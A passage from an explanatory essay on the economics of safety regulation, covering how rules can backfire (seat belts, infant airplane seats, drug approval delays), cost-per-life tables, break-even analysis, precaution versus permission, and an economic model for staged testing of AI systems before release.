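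The inspector general found other costs missing from the analysis of the 2008 rule, including extra liability insurance. The EPA's training course also recommended steps the rule did not require, such as covering sandboxes and cleaning tools at the end of the day. The inspector general thought many contractors would treat these steps as mandatory.

The benefits were uncertain too. The EPA based them on the earnings that children lose when lead lowers their IQ, but its scientific advisers considered the data inadequate for estimating the change in IQ. In the model, containing the dust even did more good than both containing it and cleaning up afterward. The agency acknowledged that such results were unreasonable but didn't find the cause.

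The inspector general recommended that the EPA redo the calculation. Agency officials refused, arguing that the benefits would outweigh the costs even if they had underestimated the costs. Their figures give this some support, because the costs would have to be 69% higher to exceed the lower estimate of benefits. But this margin depends on the same doubtful model of children's IQ. The agency eventually updated its economic analysis. Neltner (2018), of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, reports that the EPA completed a review in April 2018 and decided to leave the rule unchanged.

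Some people wanted contractors to notify the EPA before each job, so that inspectors would know where to look for violations. The EPA (2008) rejected this idea when it issued the rule, partly because it would have received millions of notices a year. It also reasoned that contractors who ignored the safety requirements would not send notices either, so inspectors would end up visiting those who were trying to comply.

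It is still hard to tell whether the 75% assumption was right. The EPA's inspector general reviewed the rule again in *EPA Not Effectively Implementing the Lead-Based Paint Renovation, Repair and Painting Rule* (2019). According to AIHA's *EPA Lacks Effective Strategy for Implementing, Enforcing Lead-Based Paint Rule* (2019), a summary by a professional association for workplace health specialists, the EPA had not defined measurable outcomes for the program and was not tracking the resources it used. An analyst applying the formula to the lead-paint rule would therefore have trouble finding even the cost of enforcement.

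Because the agency lacked good data on how customers respond to higher prices, it also assumed zero displacement, meaning that the rule would not reduce the amount of work professionals do. Yet the EPA recognised that homeowners could do the work themselves or hire a contractor who ignores the rule, and that small contractors are hard to identify and monitor. It warned that without enforcement and public education, the rule could increase demand for renovations that don't follow it.

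## How a safety rule can do more harm than good

The EPA feared that its lead-paint rule could send homeowners to contractors who ignored it. A rule can also cause harm through the people who obey it, and economists have described four main ways this can happen. In offsetting behaviour, people take more risks because a rule has made them safer. In risk substitution, people or firms reduce one danger by moving to another. Delay keeps a useful product off the market while its maker proves that it works. Finally, a rule's costs leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

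If a safety rule creates more harm than it prevents, it increases deaths as well as spending. That is a more serious objection than saying the rule saves lives at too high a price.

### Drivers who feel safer

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit new safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be about 20% higher without these features.

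The economist Sam Peltzman thought these studies had left out the driver's reaction. Driving fast saves time but makes a crash more likely. If crashes become less dangerous for drivers, they have less reason to slow down. Suppose the new features halve the chance that a crash kills the people in the car, and drivers respond by having 50% more crashes. Their own risk of death still falls by a quarter, but the risk to pedestrians rises by half.

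Peltzman tested the idea in a 1975 article, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. He used the years before the rules to estimate how death rates depended on factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers. He then projected what the rates would have been without the rules and found that the actual rates were about as high. Fewer car occupants died than he projected, but more pedestrians did. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a separate study for the American Enterprise Institute, was more cautious and found evidence of "some increase in driver risk-taking".

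A weakness of this method is that it attributes to the rules anything unusual that happened on American roads after they took effect. A modest error in the projection could hide thousands of saved lives. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

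Robertson's later paper, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), examined individual vehicles instead of national trends. It used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for their type and age. Vehicles that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Robertson estimated that there were about 37,000 fewer deaths in total.

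Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because American states passed them at different times. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) compares belt use and deaths across the states over this period. It counts deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts encourage careless driving, pedestrian deaths should rise as more drivers wear them.

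Cohen and Einav found no significant rise in deaths among people outside cars. Inside cars, each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. They could also explain why some earlier studies had supported Peltzman. Drivers are more likely to wear a belt when the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts never make anyone careless. When Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in belt use that the new laws produced, the apparent effect on people outside cars became insignificant.

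*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among occupants by 5% to 9%. Weaker laws, which let the police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. The main results again showed no change in deaths among other road users. But when the economists gave populous states more weight, three of their four models linked a switch from a weak law to a strong one with more deaths outside cars.

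Even if that link is real, it would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other road users died each year in the period Cohen and Einav studied. A 5% fall in occupant deaths would save about 1,750 lives a year, so deaths among other road users would have to rise by 35% to offset it.

Drivers could also offset some of their own protection by driving faster. Laboratory evidence suggests that a belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents, and Cohen and Einav found that a strong law raises belt use by about 22 percentage points. If belt use rose from 30% to 52%, deaths in cars should fall by about 11%, but Anderson and colleagues measured a fall of 5% to 9%.

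Offsetting behaviour could explain this gap, but so could differences between drivers who obey a belt law and those who don't. Cautious people are more likely to comply, and the drivers who stay unbelted may be the ones who crash most. On these figures, offsetting behaviour removes at most about half of the benefit, and possibly none.

Offsetting behaviour may be stronger for some other products. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found that child-resistant caps on medicine bottles did not reduce poisonings, apparently because parents became less careful and sometimes left the caps off. He also suggested that parents who trust the caps may leave all their medicines on the kitchen counter, including bottles that don't have them.

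In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the law professors Rascoff and Revesz doubt that this result applies widely. A safety cap could instead remind parents that medicines are dangerous and make them more careful with every bottle. They also note that people who take more risk usually get something in return. A driver who goes from 60 to 65mph after putting on a belt arrives earlier and presumably thinks this is worth the danger, but the pedestrians along the way get nothing for the extra risk they face.

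### Families who drive instead of flying

When the US government banned cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, as a cancer risk, consumers turned to saccharin, which later caused cancer in laboratory rats. Sometimes the required precaution is itself dangerous. Manufacturers treated children's pajamas with a chemical called Tris to protect against fire, but it increased the children's risk of some cancers.

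Fuel economy standards are another example, one the law professor Cass Sunstein uses. They may lead people to drive smaller cars, which protect their occupants less well in a crash. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the US highway safety agency had not adequately considered this danger, though a dissenting judge thought it had.

The best-known calculation of risk substitution is about babies on planes. US airlines let children under two travel free on a parent's lap, and in a crash these children are more likely to die than children in a safety seat. By 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning to require safety seats. Parents would then probably have to buy an extra ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous for the whole family.

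Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families would have to switch from flying to driving before the rule cost more lives than it saved. They first estimated how many lives it could save. Children under two boarded about 6.5 million flights a year, and 27.7 people died for every 100 million boardings, which implies about 1.8 deaths a year among these children. A child seat might help only in crashes that someone survived. Those crashes accounted for 30% of deaths, or about 0.54 of the 1.8 deaths a year.

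The doctors then assumed that a child in a safety seat has half the average passenger's risk of dying in such a crash, and that a child on a lap has 2.5 times the risk of one in a seat. Under these assumptions, about 0.68 children would die each year without seats and 0.27 with them, so the rule would save about 0.4 lives a year.

To estimate the added road deaths, they assumed that a family of three would drive an extra 300 miles for each flight it gave up. They used a road death rate 70% below the average, because parents of small children tend to be sober, past their most dangerous years as drivers and more likely than average to be on a safe highway. Even so, their figures imply about two road deaths for every million flights that families replace, compared with about 0.8 deaths in the air. If every family with a baby switched to driving, there would be about 7.5 extra deaths a year.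 The rule would therefore cause as many deaths as it prevents if 5.4% of families switched.

This threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of families that can switch before the rule costs lives |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.4% |
| Families drive 200 extra miles per flight, not 300 | About 13% |
| Families' road risk is a fifth of the national average, not three-tenths | About 12% |
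| Families' road risk equals the national average | About 1% |

The case against the rule depends on how many families would switch, which Newman and colleagues did not estimate. In 1995 the FAA had estimated that about 20% would switch and predicted a net increase of 82 deaths over ten years. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, thought the 20% estimate was too high, and the American Academy of Pediatrics said that no data supported the concern.

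The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later returned to its original position. Its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) calculated that a rule would raise the cost of an average family's trip by 45% and cause 72 more deaths over ten years. But the agency had again assumed how many families would switch to driving, from a third on trips under 500 miles to 5% on trips over 1,000 miles. It also multiplied the road risk by 0.53 to allow for careful family drivers, citing an article by Newman and colleagues that actually gives 0.3. Using 0.3 would reduce the 72 deaths to about 41.

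Flying had also become much safer, which weakens the case for the rule. The FAA found that safety seats could have saved three infants in the previous 32 years and none in the last 17, and it expected them to save at most one every 10 to 15 years. If the rule saves one child a decade, the road figures in the 2003 article imply that it causes more deaths than it prevents once about 1% of families switch to driving.

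There is good evidence that at least that many travellers will switch to driving when flying becomes less attractive. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) studied the introduction of baggage screening at American airports, which began at different times in different places. Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6%, with larger falls on shorter trips, where driving is a realistic alternative. The number of connecting passengers on the same flights, who were not screened again, did not fall. The paper roughly estimates that the extra driving led to more than 100 deaths.

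Fear, like inconvenience, can lead travellers to drive instead of fly. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimated that travellers' response to the attacks caused 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001. Those travellers were reacting to terrorism rather than a rule, but the estimate shows how dangerous a large shift to driving can be.

The FAA's conclusion is therefore probably right, even if its figure of 72 deaths is too high. It hasn't required the seats, and US regulations still allow an adult to hold a child under two. Newman and colleagues also mention a policy of letting families use an empty neighbouring seat for free, which may protect some babies without sending anyone onto the roads.

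Rascoff and Revesz object more generally that critics of regulation usually look for bad side effects, though side effects can also be good. For example, the US government limited carbon monoxide from car exhausts to reduce air pollution. Between 1970 and 1987, accidental deaths from carbon monoxide fell by half, even though growth in the population and the number of cars should have doubled them. Rascoff and Revesz want agencies to count both kinds of side effect. This would strengthen the case for some rules, but it wouldn't justify the proposal for child seats unless someone found a benefit large enough to outweigh the road deaths.

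### Patients who wait for a drug

Thalidomide, a drug that doctors in many countries prescribed to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe birth defects, and its makers withdrew it in 1961. American law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug worked.

According to an article from the Cato Institute, the FDA approved an average of 50 innovative drugs a year between 1955 and 1960, but only 17 a year between 1965 and 1970. By 1976, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Development took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

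Whether this delay causes more deaths than it prevents depends on how much better the new drugs are than existing treatments. Suppose companies develop ten drugs. Nine would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 2,000 people before doctors noticed. A rule that keeps the bad drug off the market but delays the others by two years prevents 2,000 deaths and causes 18,000. If each of the nine drugs is only slightly better than what patients already take and would save 50 lives a year, the delay causes 900 deaths and the rule is worthwhile.

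Peltzman tried to measure this trade-off in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the pattern before 1962 to estimate the number of drugs that companies would have introduced without the new law, and used drug sales to estimate their value to patients. He set this loss against the money patients saved by not buying drugs that didn't work. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile of Peltzman, reports that he estimated the law's net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* reports that in his analysis the cost of delay exceeded the benefits by orders of magnitude.

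The fall in new drugs probably had other causes too. Fewer new drugs also reached the market in Britain in the 1960s, although British law did not yet require companies to prove that drugs worked. Thalidomide had made companies everywhere more cautious, and they may already have made many of the easier discoveries.

Peltzman's method may also have undervalued the law's benefits. He assumed that doctors and patients soon found out which drugs worked and stopped buying the others. But when the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,050 ineffective. Many had been on sale for years, so experience alone had not driven them out. Trials also produce knowledge that helps doctors choose between treatments for decades, and drug sales from before the law can't measure the value of that knowledge.

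The economist Casey Mulligan returned to the question in *Peltzman Revisited*, using two more recent changes. In 2017 Congress renewed a law that had made it easier to bring generic drugs to market. More manufacturers entered and prices fell. Mulligan calculates that cheaper generics discourage some innovation, but consumers gain more than they lose. In 2020 the FDA approved Covid-19 vaccines unusually quickly. He finds that the net benefits were unprecedented because the vaccines helped the whole economy as well as people's health.

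The vaccines show how much harm a delay can do in an emergency. They are weaker evidence against the 1962 law, because the companies still ran large trials to show that the vaccines worked. Regulators saved time mainly by reviewing data as it arrived and accepting a shorter follow-up. The generic drugs were copies of medicines that had already passed their trials. So Mulligan's cases support faster approval more than dropping the requirement for proof.

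Officials may also allow too much delay because its victims are hard to identify. Thalidomide caused distinctive injuries that doctors could trace to the drug. When a patient dies of heart disease a year before a better treatment arrives, the death is attributed to the disease, and even afterwards nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. Officials can therefore expect newspaper stories and congressional hearings if they approve a dangerous drug, but if they delay a good one, they may never hear a complaint from the people it would have helped.

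David Bishai, a doctor and economist, described the same problem with child seats in *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes* (2003). Investigators know the name of every baby who dies in a plane crash, but they can't know whether the parents of a baby who died on the highway would have flown if it had cost $100 less. Bishai connects this to the "rule of rescue", people's tendency to put identifiable lives ahead of statistical ones. He thinks this preference is human and that policymakers can't simply dismiss it as irrational, but he warns that it can lead to more deaths.

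### "Richer is safer"

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in a 1980 essay, *Richer Is Safer*, and a 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, that a costly safety rule can be dangerous because it leaves people poorer. Wealthier people and countries are generally healthier. They can afford better food, housing and medical care, which protect them against many dangers, including some that nobody has foreseen. If a rule makes people spend this money on preventing one small danger, they may be more exposed to all the others.

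In 1990 Ralph Keeney, who studies how to analyse difficult decisions, estimated how much a rule must cost to cause one death. He used American data on death rates at different incomes, and assumed that people who lose income take on the higher death rate of those who are slightly poorer. Suppose a rule costs 100,000 households $72.50 each, and the loss raises the chance of a death in each household by one in 100,000. The rule then causes, on average, one death for $7.25 million. That figure is Keeney's estimate in 1980 dollars, according to Rascoff and Revesz, who convert it to $14.7 million in 1999 dollars. It would be around $28 million today. Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Viscusi reached a similar figure in 1999, arguing that a rule costing more than $15 million for each life it saves will cause more deaths than it prevents.

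Several American judges adopted the idea. In a 1991 case about a workplace safety rule, a union argued that a weaker rule would necessarily be worse for workers. Judge Stephen Williams disagreed, writing that a stricter rule means higher prices, fewer jobs or lower wages, and that "larger incomes enable people to lead safer lives".

Rascoff and Revesz think the reasoning may reverse cause and effect. Illness can make people poor by making it harder to earn a living and bringing medical bills. If this explains most of the link between income and health, a rule that takes a little money from healthy people won't kill them. One sophisticated attempt to separate the effect of income on health from the effect of health on income was inconclusive.

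The effect of a rule's cost on health also depends on who pays. The cost may affect health if it falls on poor families, but Rascoff and Revesz note that it is unlikely to do so if it falls on a billionaire. The risk to poor families could be a reason to make someone else pay, and not necessarily a reason to weaken the rule.

They also point out that the money spent to comply with a rule becomes someone else's income. If a factory has to buy equipment to clean its smoke, the people who make the equipment earn more and, by the same logic, should become healthier. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the factory would otherwise have spent the money on something else, which would also have raised other people's incomes.

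Even if Keeney's estimate is right, few rules that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test would cause more deaths than they prevent. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so a rule that costs $20 million for each life it saves would fail that test, though by Keeney's figure it would still save more people than it killed. Subtracting both the full cost and the induced deaths from a rule's benefits would also count part of the loss twice, because the cost already includes money people would have spent on their health.

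In the earlier example of an invented industry, the rule costs $48 million a year, which would cause 1.7 deaths at one death per $28 million. If the $100 million of harm it prevents consisted entirely of deaths, that would represent seven lives. Wildavsky's argument matters most for rules that cost far more per life saved than this one, and critics of regulation have published tables suggesting that many such rules exist.

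### What it costs to save a life

Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, compiled the most influential of these tables for a 1986 article, *A Review of the Record*. It listed 44 rules that agencies had adopted, proposed or rejected. The cost per life saved ranged from $100,000, for rules such as the one on steering columns, to $72 billion, for a proposed limit on workers' exposure to formaldehyde. If every $15 million of spending causes one death, a rule that costs $72 billion per life saved would cause 4,800 deaths for each life it saved.

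Tammy Tengs and colleagues published a much longer list in 1995, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*. It covered 587 measures, including medical treatments as well as safety rules, and gave the cost of each year of life saved. This measure gives more weight to saving a child than to saving someone very old. The median was $42,000 overall, but it varied greatly between types of measure:

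| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2.8 million |

Newman and colleagues used this list to judge a rule requiring child seats on aircraft. Even if no family switched to driving and the seats added only $20 to each round trip, the rule would cost $4.3 million per year of life saved. That is more than 60 times the median cost of other ways of preventing fatal injuries, and more than 33,000 times the cost of requiring belts and child seats in cars. If each ticket cost $200, the rule would cost about $1.3 billion per life saved.

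Governments could save many more lives by moving money from expensive measures to cheap ones. But when an agency drops a toxic-substance rule, the money a chemical company saves doesn't automatically pay for vaccinations or ambulances. Unless someone moves the money, cancelling the rule means fewer lives saved.

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling challenged Morrall's figures in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). She found that he had often replaced the agencies' estimates of risk with his own much lower ones, which made each rule appear to save fewer lives. He had also discounted future lives by 10% a year, so lives saved later counted for less. When she reversed the two adjustments, most of the huge costs became far smaller. Some of the most expensive rules had never taken effect, so they were weak evidence that American regulation was wasting money. Heinzerling and the economist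 Frank Ackerman later made a similar complaint about research based on the list by Tengs and colleagues, because agencies had never implemented most of the environmental measures on it.

Discounting makes the most difference for diseases such as cancer, which can appear decades after someone breathes in a chemical. Suppose a rule costs $100 million now and prevents 20 deaths in 30 years' time:

| Yearly discount rate for lives | Apparent cost per life saved |
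|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million |
| 3% | $12 million |
| 10% | $87 million |

The same rule looks cheap in the first row and absurdly expensive in the last, though it prevents 20 deaths in both. Rules that prevent accidents save lives almost immediately, so discounting hardly affects them. Discounting helps explain why toxic-substance rules did so badly in Morrall's table.

Economists have a serious reason for discounting lives. If an agency discounts money but not lives, it can always save more people by waiting, because money invested for a year will buy more safety the next year, and so it would never act. But this argument doesn't justify a rate as high as 10%, and the effect of discounting is large enough that a table should show the undiscounted number of deaths beside the cost.

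Heinzerling's critique undermined the practice of citing a single figure from a table as if someone had measured it. The cost of each life saved depends on estimates of risk and on how much we choose to value the future, and people who disagree about a rule often disagree about those first. But her critique doesn't make every expensive rule a good one. Newman and colleagues showed their assumptions and varied them, and a child-seat rule looked bad in nearly every case.

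### When everyone obeys

Offsetting behaviour requires someone to be careless, such as a driver who speeds or a parent who leaves the cap off a medicine bottle, though the driver may still be wearing the seat belt that the law requires. Risk substitution can happen without any bad behaviour, since a family that drives because it can't afford another plane ticket has done nothing wrong. Delay and lost income result from obeying the rule. A new drug is delayed, for example, because the company follows the law and waits for approval before selling it. People who evade a rule avoid most of its costs.

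Stricter enforcement therefore doesn't solve these problems and can make them worse. In the invented industry, each firm that complies prevents $5 million of harm a year. Suppose its precautions also create $6 million of new harm. With 20 firms complying, the rule would have a net cost of $68 million a year. If the ten evaders also complied, the net cost would rise to $90 million.

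## Weighing costs and benefits when a technology is new

The doctors who estimated the effects of child seats on planes had decades of crash records, but an analyst studying a rule for a new technology has to make similar estimates without such records.

With a new technology, too few accidents have happened to show how likely the next one is, and the worst possible accident may be far larger than any so far. The compliance rate is a guess because there are few earlier rules to go by. The products that a rule would keep off the market are even harder to value. Peltzman could compare the drugs that companies introduced before and after the 1962 law, but a new industry has no such record.

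Agencies often leave costs or benefits unquantified, even for familiar technologies. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) covers 30 major rules that the White House budget office reviewed in the 2023 fiscal year, excluding those that mainly transfer money between groups. For 36.7% of them, the agency did not quantify either costs or benefits. Agencies quantify costs more often than benefits. In one set of analyses of education rules, 71% included a dollar value for costs and only 4% included one for benefits.

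### Break-even analysis

If one number is missing, an analyst can still calculate its switch point, the value at which the rule's benefits equal its costs. The Food and Drug Administration did this in 2015 for a rule that made food companies guard against contamination and keep records of where their food went. Outbreaks of food poisoning are sporadic, so the agency couldn't predict how many the rule would prevent. Instead, it calculated how effective the rule would need to be to break even.

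Consider a rule that costs $500 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule breaks even when

reduction in yearly probability × $1 trillion = $500 million

The annual chance of the disaster therefore has to fall by 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. A drop from 0.20% to 0.15% would be enough.

That sounds easy, but how easy it is depends on the size of the original risk:

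| Yearly chance of disaster without the rule | Share of the risk that the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% |
| 0.01% | Impossible |

Firms that evade a rule can keep it from reducing risk enough to justify its costs. If the yearly chance of harm is 0.1% and evaders account for 60% of it, making every other firm perfectly safe would lower that chance by only 0.04 percentage points, too little for the rule to break even.

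Anyone who accepts the $500 million and $1 trillion figures but still thinks the rule is a bad bargain must believe that it would lower the probability by less than 0.05 percentage points. But the calculation gives no reason to think that the rule would lower the probability at all. A law that makes companies publish safety plans might not change how they behave. The calculation also doesn't show that the rule is the best use of the money, since another policy might reduce the same risk for half the price.

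The $500 million may also be too low. If the rule keeps products worth $2 billion a year off the market, it has to lower the probability by 0.25 percentage points. A critic can also use the same method against the rule. If there is a 0.05% chance each year that it prevents an invention worth $1 trillion, its expected cost doubles from $500 million to $1 billion, and so does the reduction it has to achieve. Anyone can justify almost any conclusion by multiplying a large enough loss by a made-up probability. The calculation is persuasive only with evidence about the change in probability, for example from near misses, safety tests or accidents with similar technologies.

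### Precaution or permission

When the evidence can't settle whether a rule is worthwhile, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it is real. In the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions require the people introducing a technology to prove first that it is safe.

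Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Selling a new drug might kill patients, but so might keeping it off the market, so the principle forbids both. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook others.

Sunstein's objection doesn't affect the Rio version of the precautionary principle, which only rules out one excuse for doing nothing and leaves open how much to do. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a more demanding version, in which governments choose the option with the least bad worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, have little to gain by taking the risk and could hardly accept the worst outcome. This version is unlikely to apply to a technology that might cure diseases, because there would be much to gain. Sunstein himself supports a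 narrower principle for catastrophes.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, argued for the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. His argument assumes that most fears about new technologies turn out to be exaggerated, that people adapt, and that courts and existing laws can deal with any harm. His main example is the internet, which grew quickly in the United States while companies could mostly launch services without asking the government first.

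Some inventions have caused serious harm under that default. *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, cites two by Thomas Midgley, the lead additive for petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Both were very useful, but the additive caused lead poisoning and Freon damaged the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned them. The commentary still argues that a pause on AI would delay its benefits and that fears about AI should rest on more than speculation.

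Two harmful inventions cast doubt on Thierer's assumption that governments can correct mistakes afterwards, though they don't refute his claim that most fears are exaggerated. American drivers, for example, went on using leaded petrol from the 1920s to the 1990s. Courts also do little to deter firms that can't pay damages. Thierer accepts that precaution may be right where harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, so his disagreement with Sunstein is largely about which technologies could cause such harm.

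### The value of waiting

Caution can be justified without a special principle. In a 1974 article about developing natural land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way. Someone who delays flooding a valley for a dam can still preserve it if they learn that it is valuable. The result holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

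The same reasoning applies to a product. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of bringing $20 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of doing $100 billion in harm. Delaying it by a year reduces the benefits by $1 billion. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent, and waiting reveals whether it will happen | $8 billion | $17.1 billion |
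| The harm is permanent, and waiting reveals nothing | $8 billion | $7.1 billion |
| A quick withdrawal would limit the harm to $5 billion, and waiting reveals the danger | $17.5 billion | $17.1 billion |

In the first row, an analyst who looked only at the expected value of releasing the product would approve it and give up $9.1 billion. There is no case for waiting if nobody learns anything during the delay, or if the harm is easy to stop.

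Delaying a technology or requiring precautions can also cause irreversible losses. A patient who dies before a drug arrives can't benefit from later evidence that it was safe, and a company can't recover money it spent on precautions that turn out to be useless. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports keeping options open, which can mean either regulating or holding off.

### When the worst cases dominate

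Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in a 2009 article on climate change that extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. Whether they do depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. If it falls slowly, statisticians say the distribution has a fat tail. The invented probabilities below show the difference between a fat tail and a thin one.

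| Size of loss | Fat tail: yearly chance | Fat tail: expected loss | Thin tail: yearly chance | Thin tail: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 2% | $200 million | 0.1% | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | $400 million | 0.001% | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% | $800 million | 0.00001% | $0.1 million |

An analyst can ignore the largest losses with the thin tail but not with the fat tail, where each row adds twice as much to the expected loss as the row above it. If that pattern continues, the expected loss has no limit, and an analyst who stops at $1 trillion leaves out most of it.

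Weitzman reached a similar result from two assumptions. The first is that people with little data can't rule out extreme outcomes, so their estimates should have fat tails. The second is that each dollar matters more to people as they get poorer, without any upper limit. Together these imply that society should give up almost any amount today to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weitzman didn't take this literally. He thought analysts had to cap the value of avoiding a catastrophe, but he warned that their answer would then depend heavily on the cap they chose.

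The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special conditions, including the assumption that a dollar's value rises without limit. The economist Robert Pindyck showed that if that value has a limit, willingness to pay is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Society also can't spend most of its income on each possible catastrophe, and Weitzman's own list included asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems.

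Valuing the lives of all 340 million Americans at the official $14.2 million each gives one possible upper limit on the loss, about $4.8 quadrillion. The $500 million rule would then break even if it lowered the yearly chance of everyone in the country dying by about one in ten million. Nobody can measure a change that small. The official value is also based on small risks to individuals, so it may not apply to the loss of a whole society.

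Weitzman gives analysts a good reason not to assume that the worst accident so far is the worst possible, but they can't use his argument to determine whether a particular rule makes the extreme cases less likely.

### Testing an AI system before its release

Economists have recently built formal models of how to regulate AI when nobody knows how dangerous it is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a single developer that can release an AI system to everyone, test it on a limited number of users first, or withhold it. Users consider the harm they expect the system to do to them. But the system may also harm everyone else, in proportion to the number of users, and the developer bears little or none of this harm. The developer also expects less harm than the regulator does.

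In the model, releasing the system benefits society when

u − i ≥ (N + χ) × e

Here u is the system's value to a user, i is the harm the user expects to suffer from it, N is the number of households, and e is the expected harm that one more user does to each household. The developer's own share of the harm, χ, is either zero or the same as one household's. An unregulated developer replaces N + χ with χ and e with its own lower estimate.

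Suppose a product is worth $100 a year to each user after any harm to that user, and any of a million households might use it. It is either harmless to everyone else or does $1,000 of harm per user each year, spread across the whole population. The regulator puts the chance that it is harmful at 20%, and the developer puts it at 4%. The regulator therefore expects $200 of harm per user and would not release the product to everyone. The developer would, because its own share of the harm is less than a cent per user.

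A tax equal to whatever harm occurs would not stop the developer, because it expects to pay $40 per user and to make a profit of $60. The tax would work if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm the regulator expects, but an optimistic developer would still run too large a test, because it overestimates the chance that the test will lead to a profitable release. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is, but developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried.

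Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the number of users directly. It would allow a full release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it would allow a limited test and use the results to decide whether to approve the system or withdraw it. The limit doesn't depend on what the developer believes, so the regulator doesn't need to know those beliefs.

In the example, a year-long test on 10,000 people has an expected net cost of $1 million. If the test reliably reveals any harm, the regulator has an 80% chance of being able to approve a product worth $100 million a year. A ban would give up that chance, and releasing the product to everyone immediately would have an expected net cost of $100 million in the first year.

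Different assumptions would change the policy:

- If nobody can reverse a release, a test can't protect anyone from its consequences. The regulator then has to approve or forbid the system in advance, according to its expected benefits and harms.
- If developers know much more than regulators, largely agree with them about the risks and can pay for the damage, making them pay afterwards works well. If developers can't pay, that approach fails, but limits on users still work.
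- The test has to reveal the danger. A test on 10,000 people will probably miss a harm that takes ten years to appear or that only one user in a million would cause.

The economists also judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 4% estimate was right, immediate release had an expected first-year gain of $60 million, and the regulator delayed a good product. The economists also assume that the developer obeys the limit on users. A developer might evade it, so the policy can work only as well as it is enforced.

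Versions of the policy already exist. Britain's financial regulator introduced a "sandbox" in 2015 that lets firms try products on a limited number of customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Some developers also limit releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about possible risks before offering it more widely.

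### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

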